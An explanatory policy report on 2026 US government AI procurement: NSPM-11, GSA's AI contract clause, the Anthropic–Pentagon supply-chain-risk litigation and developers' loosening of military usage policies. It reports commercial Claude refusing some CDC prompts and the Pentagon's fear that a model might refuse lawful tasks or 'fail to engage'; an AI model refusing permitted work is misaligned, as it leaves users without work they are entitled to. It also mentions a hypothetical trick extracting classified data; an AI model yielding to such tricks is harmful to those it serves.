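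The rule on modifications could also slow safety fixes. If a developer discovers that a simple trick makes its model reveal classified material to the wrong users, it will want to patch the model within hours, but it would first have to work out whether the patch was "material" and, if so, get approval. An agency could avoid the delay by approving urgent security fixes in advance.

Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by supplying the military through a company such as Palantir. NSPM-11 doesn't define a pattern, so it's unclear whether refusing the same term in several negotiations would count as one. The policies also ban ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so in principle a company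 could lose its contracts for helping an agency spy illegally.

NSPM-11 lets an agency head waive the termination rule for up to a year, for example to keep an operation running or to test a model. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver provision implies that the government might need a company it wants to drop. A list of waivers would be some of the best available evidence of the government's dependence on vendors, but NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to disclose them to Congress or the public.

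The memorandum also requires agencies to test the AI systems they adopt and ensure that they are reliable and controllable. It keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop standard testing methods.

The Pentagon was due to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September. Other officials were due to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex by the same date. Agencies had until 3 October to change their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that agencies would turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

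The Pentagon's public actions are consistent with these orders. By September it had added more vendors to GenAI.mil and, by its own account, moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models. But the Pentagon had signed up Anthropic's competitors before Trump issued NSPM-11, so it might have taken both steps without the memorandum. Terminations and waivers would be better evidence of the memorandum's effect, but they are easier to keep secret.

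### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA tried to apply similar terms to civilian procurement. It published a draft clause on 6 March 2026, about a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that the draft included one of the conditions Anthropic had objected to. GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September, effective 19 October.

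| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order | Licence to use the model; no return to the March wording reported |
| Refusals | None based on a vendor's "discretionary policies" | Ban reportedly kept | No change reported |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, subject to the law and mandatory government clauses |
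| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident | Within 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | Within 72 hours, if an incident affects the model and may affect government data |
| Exit rights | Data export in open formats; suspension until the vendor fixes the problem | Adds notice and a chance to correct bias before termination for cause | Data export in open or standard formats; suspension "at any time" |

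The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract. The scope of its ban on refusals was unclear, because GSA added that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would probably have had to switch off an external filter that blocked requests under its usage policy, but it could have left in place a refusal that it had trained into the model.

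GSA did not define "discretionary policies" either. Many developers block detailed questions about making biological weapons, but no federal statute requires a chatbot to refuse them. A health agency studying how to detect these weapons would have had a lawful purpose for asking and could have argued that the block was discretionary. The draft put safeguards against catastrophic misuse at risk, as well as the restrictions on surveillance and weapons that had caused the Pentagon dispute.

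In June GSA limited the licence to the work described in each contract or order and to the product's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists the ban on refusals among the obligations that remained. The two terms are hard to reconcile, because a vendor could argue that its safeguards are part of the commercial product the agency agreed to buy, and the agency could reply that the clause forbids refusals.

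The final text seems to leave this unresolved. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the September changes in detail but mentions neither the licence nor refusals, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that GSA kept the June wording.

All three versions of the clause override the vendor's own terms where the two conflict, but the narrower licence makes conflicts rarer. If an agency buys a model to summarise benefit claims, a vendor's ban on mass surveillance doesn't interfere with the work. If the order is for surveillance, the vendor can see that and decline to sign. The March licence would have let an agency buy a model for benefit claims and later use it for surveillance.

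The clause also makes a developer's usage policy harder to enforce. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, so a vendor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) lists the same requirement in the June version. Agencies have good reason to keep contractors from reading their files, but a developer that can't see the prompts will struggle to tell whether anyone is breaking its rules.

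### Reporting, testing and leaving

The incident rules mainly protect data. The final text requires vendors to report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and then send daily updates until it is resolved. If a model gave a caseworker dangerous medical advice but no data leaked, the vendor would probably not have to report it under this rule. GSA also lets vendors reuse reports they already file under FedRAMP and other federal cybersecurity rules, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

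Other terms come closer to oversight of the model itself. Vendors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. The government can run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness. It also gets an audit trail when a system works through intermediate steps such as searching documents. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the trail summarizes the steps the system records but does not explain its internal reasoning. An inspector general could still use it to see which files a system had consulted before an agency made a bad decision.

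The exit terms should help an agency that wants to change vendors. The vendor must support exporting government data in formats other systems can read, and may not impose restrictions that materially obstruct a move. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the government's data and any custom versions of the model, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

An agency can take its data to another vendor, but it may not be able to take a customised model. If it has paid to adapt Claude to its case files, those adaptations won't work in ChatGPT, and it will have to pay for similar work again. The clause also doesn't cover every existing deal immediately, because GSA is adding it in batches to schedule contracts, such as the one through which agencies buy Claude.

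### What the comments changed

Industry objected strongly to the March draft because commercial vendors didn't want to give up ownership of their technology or rewrite their standard terms for one customer. Mondaq's analysis gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for an upstream AI developer whose terms it had no power to negotiate.

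The Foundation for American Innovation, which is sympathetic to the administration's aims, warned in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that the draft would undermine Trump's own AI policy. GSA then dropped both the outright ban on foreign AI components and the broad licence. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes.

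GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and several of the final changes match what commenters had requested:

- Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data", and the final clause applies its requirements to subcontractors only if they handle government data.
- BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the "unbiased AI" duty to commercially reasonable efforts. The final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.
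- Tillipman proposed a test for when records of the government's AI use reveal how it works. The clause now contains a similar definition.

Civil society groups also helped to weaken the "unbiased AI" terms, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups had raised as a main concern. The March version required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, but the stricter June version required them to ensure that their models complied. GSA removed most of this language in September, and Tillipman reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

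The executive order still applies, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought that the final text left less room for political abuse, but that an official could still try to pressure a vendor. The right to suspend a model "at any time" makes this easier than it was under the June version, which tied suspension to performance problems.

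The retreat shows that vendors had bargaining power when they objected together. GSA needs companies to keep selling through its schedules, and the government's commercial buying rules favour terms that other customers also accept. The Pentagon was negotiating separately with a few developers, each of which knew a competitor might accept what it refused. This probably helped the Pentagon get its "any lawful use" terms from OpenAI while GSA was making concessions, although the Pentagon was also much more willing than GSA to punish a refusal.

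### Who should set the limits?

The administration argues that elected officials and their subordinates should decide how the government uses AI within the law. Trump's memorandum bases public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund an operation, but neither can remove an AI company's board. Limits that vary by vendor are also arbitrary, since a commander might have to abandon a lawful task with one model but could complete it with another. Some critics of military AI, such as Heidy Khlaaf, share part of this concern.

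The government also needs to know that its tools will keep working. Elon Musk's short-lived threat to retire the Dragon spacecraft showed how quickly a supplier's owner can turn a personal quarrel into a risk for a public programme. This is a strong argument against letting a vendor switch off a model during an operation, but a weaker one for requiring vendors to permit every lawful use from the start. An agency that knows a vendor's limits when it signs can buy another model for the excluded tasks.

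Critics reply that "lawful" often means whatever the executive's lawyers say. Courts can correct them, but only if someone brings a case, and a person under secret surveillance may never learn of it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, which is common wording in presidential directives. People can still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but not just because an agency has ignored the memorandum's promises.

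The executive branch can also change some of the limits on its own conduct without congressional approval. NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and to review it every year. A developer might accept "any lawful use" partly because it trusts the existing policy, then find that the Pentagon has loosened it. The contract would protect the developer only if it locked in the older policy or set a separate limit.

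The critics are right that a vendor's usage policy can act as an extra check, particularly on surveillance, where technology has moved faster than statutes. But it is unreliable, because a company can drop it to win a contract and may not see enough of what the government does to enforce it. Congress could meet both sides' main concerns by writing specific limits into law. Contract terms allowing "any lawful use" would then exclude the prohibited uses whichever model an agency bought, and neither the vendor nor the Pentagon could remove those limits on its own.

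## What was the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute, and how have the courts ruled?

The dispute over who should limit military AI went to court in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on Claude and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. A judge in California has since ruled that most of the government's actions were illegal. An appeals court in Washington has upheld a narrower ban that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's work.

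### How the talks failed

The most detailed account of the talks is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote with access to both sides' emails. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial product. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

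In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses", which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made department policy in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

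Meanwhile the disagreement became public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with Anthropic. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these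 threats hard to reconcile, because a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

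Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side wanted

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given how grave a mistake could be. It objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

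The Pentagon argued that a private company should have no say over lawful military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power", and Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

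The phone call is the better example because a commander with minutes to decide can't wait for a company to answer. The Pentagon could have avoided the problem, though, by using another model for the two prohibited tasks. The executive's question is weaker evidence. Lin noted in the order that Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

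Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a broader version of its argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying something missions depend on while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

### Two statutes, two courts

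Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

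The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the statute defines the risk more broadly, so that it can come from "any person" who may sabotage an information technology product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It needed two because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days to file after it receives notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement in the federal district court in San Francisco.

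The courts soon reached different results. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the measures before her until she could decide the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they were more worried about a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude while civilian agencies were restoring it.

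### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, including the most important, that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

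Lin found evidence of motive in the government's own statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused the term in private. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and praised the company throughout. Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it an unacceptable threat. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's term would not have removed the supposed risk.

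Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin decided that this rule did not apply because the government had done much more than end a contract. She wrote that Anthropic would still have won if the rule had applied.

She also found that the government denied Anthropic due process by announcing the ban before giving the company a chance to respond. According to Mondaq (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled".

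On administrative law, Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and subversion, and that nothing in the record showed Anthropic was likely to commit either. The statute also required the Pentagon to find that no less drastic measure was reasonably available, but the Pentagon had not explained which measures it considered. The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

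Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. Lin found that the company's brief references to procurement law and Congress's control of spending were not enough to prove the claim.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

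The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should be read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so required a bad motive. Katsas disagreed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that he read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer manipulates its model by training it to refuse a task. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant to the statute.

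The majority also found enough evidence that the risk was real. The opinion says Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

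The best-documented refusals are weak evidence of how the military's version of Claude behaves, because they came from the ordinary commercial model. In 2025 that model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and in the order Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

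Both courts considered why the government had acted and whether it had treated Anthropic fairly, and they disagreed on both points.

| Question | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, because it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | No, because "any person" can "manipulate" a product |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
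| Could Anthropic alter Claude? | Not after deployment | It trains the models and could restrict later versions |
| Was a hearing after the designation enough? | No | Yes |

The D.C. Circuit and Lin gave different answers about bad motive, but the answers are compatible because the statutes use different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their disagreement about why the government acted is harder to reconcile.

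The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's account, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. Amodei had also campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished for it. But a contract dispute explains only why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop or why defence contractors had to end business unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion, while Lin also considered the wider bans, so each court may have been broadly right about the measures it reviewed.

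In its due process analysis, the D.C. Circuit majority thought that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The Pentagon's later conduct gives this view some support. In June, it refused Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to MLex. By then, though, officials had spent three months defending the designation in public and in court, and might have found it harder to change their minds than in February.

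### Could Anthropic alter a deployed model?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If this were true, it would be a strong reason to remove the model.

Anthropic gave evidence that once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them and the system can't block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

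The government dropped its claim about deployed models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit still ruled for the government, reasoning that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates that restricted them further.

The remaining worry is therefore about the next version of Claude. Testing reduces that risk but can't remove it, since a refusal that occurs only rarely might not show up in a test. The Pentagon could also have kept the version it already had, but it would have fallen behind as newer models came out.

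At the hearing in May, Katsas suggested that the Pentagon would still be worried about an unpredictable model even without a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that this unpredictability is not unique to Anthropic. Every developer that sells the Pentagon a model poses the same risk. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and cited a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lin was less receptive to this argument because much of the evidence for distrust consisted of Anthropic's public statements.

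### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, thought the majority had read section 4713 far too broadly. In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated a national security threat. The majority's definition makes this a reasonable fear. Most software has limits chosen by its maker, and buyers often want to do something those limits prevent. If every such limit counts as manipulation, the definition excludes very few vendors, and whether a vendor can be designated depends mostly on the statute's other conditions.

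Those conditions are that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the 180 days it gave itself to remove Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic had pointed out in its emergency motion that the Pentagon was contradicting itself in another way, by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

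A better argument for the Pentagon is that if it had only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could have stayed in products it bought from Palantir and other suppliers. But the Pentagon could have prevented this by telling those suppliers which models to use on its projects, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

### What the Pentagon still bans

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to expect requests to certify compliance.

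Lin's ruling removed the wider restrictions. Civilian agencies may buy and use Claude, and GSA agreed new prices with Anthropic in October. Defence contractors may use it in work for other customers. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use Claude to write software for an airline but not for the Air Force. It may have to maintain two sets of tools and keep them separate.

Even the Pentagon's own ban may have exceptions. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. It is unclear how the reported deployment fitted with the ban, but it suggests that some officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

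### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

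The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and it doesn't show how often the court let such rulings stand.

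The California case could also continue. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin made the injunction permanent in August, and National Law Review reported on 12 October that nothing further had happened in that case.

### What a government can do to a vendor that refuses

Nobody disputes that an agency may turn down a vendor whose terms it dislikes. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the agency may also be able to exclude the vendor from its contractors' work, even if the vendor is American, means well and has been open about its limits. Section 4713 also applies outside the Pentagon, so the heads of other agencies could try to use it.

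Exclusion can cost a vendor far more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even $2 billion in lost sales would be 20 times as much. Anthropic made the estimate while seeking relief in court, and assumed that all the restrictions would survive. But the estimate shows how much pressure the Pentagon can put on a large developer through its contractors, even when it buys little from the developer itself.

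Under Lin's ruling, a defence secretary can't use section 3252 to order contractors to boycott a company altogether, and officials can't punish a vendor for criticising them. It is less clear whether a president could order every agency to drop a vendor for some other reason, because Lin struck down Trump's order as retaliation but rejected the argument that he lacked the power to issue it.

These limits may be easy to avoid. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from angry social media posts and a memo that complained about its press coverage. A more careful official could say nothing in public, write a memo about the product's reliability and rely on section 4713 alone. The vendor would then struggle to prove retaliation.

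The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to companies that have accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says it controls its own safety stack. If so, it could block a military request in real time, which Anthropic could not do with a deployed model. That looks like a clearer case of control over how a product works than Anthropic's. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon is currently satisfied with the arrangement, but that could change.

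Neither ruling settles whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. The Pentagon had less need to test this once it had signed up Anthropic's competitors. The question would matter much more if only one company had a model the military thought it needed, because excluding that company would also hurt the Pentagon.

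## Have government contracts led developers to loosen their usage policies?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it kept two limits on Claude. In 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused, and the most likely reason is pressure from the Pentagon. But most of these companies had already relaxed their rules on military work in 2024 and early 2025, before they won any large Pentagon award, so contracts explain those earlier changes less well.

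### The record since 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still banned developing or using weapons but dropped the wider ban. OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy for clarity. A spokesperson then said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

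Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that a world standard for open models would emerge and should be American rather than Chinese. Scale AI, one of the contractors he listed, was already adapting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. At about the same time, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. By March 2025 Anthropic also had Claude Gov, which had a looser usage policy than the commercial one.

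After a staff revolt in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company removed this pledge from its website in February 2025.

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified networks in February 2026, but the government has not released the agreement, so it is unclear whether xAI dropped any usage restrictions to get it.

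| Date | Change | Nearest government deal |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" | Planned DARPA work; Pentagon award 17 months later |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defence agencies | Contractors already adapting Llama; GSA arrangement 10 months later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic supplies Claude Gov under looser rules | Pentagon award four months later |
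| February 2025 | Google removes its weapons and surveillance pledge | Pentagon award five months later |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and xAI accept all lawful uses on classified networks | The same agreements |
| April 2026 | Google accepts similar terms | The same agreement |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's policy sets out case-by-case national security exceptions | Existing Pentagon work |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still ban the development, purchase or use of weapons, but they now let the company make private exceptions to some rules for particular partners. Anyone who wants to know what the Pentagon may do with ChatGPT therefore has to see the terms OpenAI negotiated with it. The new version is stricter about law enforcement work, which now requires the company's approval, as national security and intelligence work already did under the October 2025 version.

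OpenAI has also narrowed its definition of autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it said it would not allow its technology to direct them. In principles published in July, it objects only to systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". Under these principles, humans don't have to approve every action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. A commander could therefore authorise attacks on radar sites in one valley for two hours and let the system choose which to hit, though many people would call such a system an autonomous weapon.

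OpenAI presents the February restrictions and the July principles as consistent. News coverage has tended to repeat the simpler version. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November that the principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

### What OpenAI agreed to in February

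OpenAI published several clauses of its 27 February agreement, which covers classified networks. The main one lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last phrase might give OpenAI grounds to object to reckless use, but the published text doesn't specify whose protocols count.

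Under the weapons clause, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of them requires it, the ban doesn't apply, and the Pentagon writes its own policy.

OpenAI says later changes to laws or policies aren't a problem because the contract refers to them as they stood at signing. The published wording only partly supports that. A sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions Pentagon policy without a date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argued that contracts don't usually freeze the law in this way. This became a practical concern in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

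The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it might have allowed a programme with some constraints, such as a limit on how long analysts could keep the data. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. The February wording did not clearly prevent this. Another clause bans domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it, so it adds no new limit.

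OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which it runs in the cloud and does not install on "edge devices" such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Keeping the model in the cloud is an obstacle when an enemy can jam the connection, but the model could still send instructions to a weapon that stays connected, or suggest targets to a human crew. The restriction may also make little difference to the Pentagon at present. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to put in a drone.

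### The March amendment

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional sentences. The first says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

Tillipman thinks the reference to applicable laws lets the Pentagon decide what the ban covers, because the Pentagon interprets those laws when it acts. If she is right, the ban covers little that wasn't already illegal.

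The second sentence is a good reason to doubt that the ban applies only to illegal surveillance. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Buying such data is often lawful, so these words would have almost no effect under the narrower reading, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. This is probably the one place where the published terms go clearly beyond existing law.

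The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap for unintended monitoring. Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign smuggling ring through purchased phone records, and the results include profiles of 200 Americans who had called its members. The Pentagon could say that it never set out to monitor them. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable side effects like this or requiring special handling when they occur, but the published clauses do neither.

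The amendment also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, a US person is usually a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student in the United States might get no protection.

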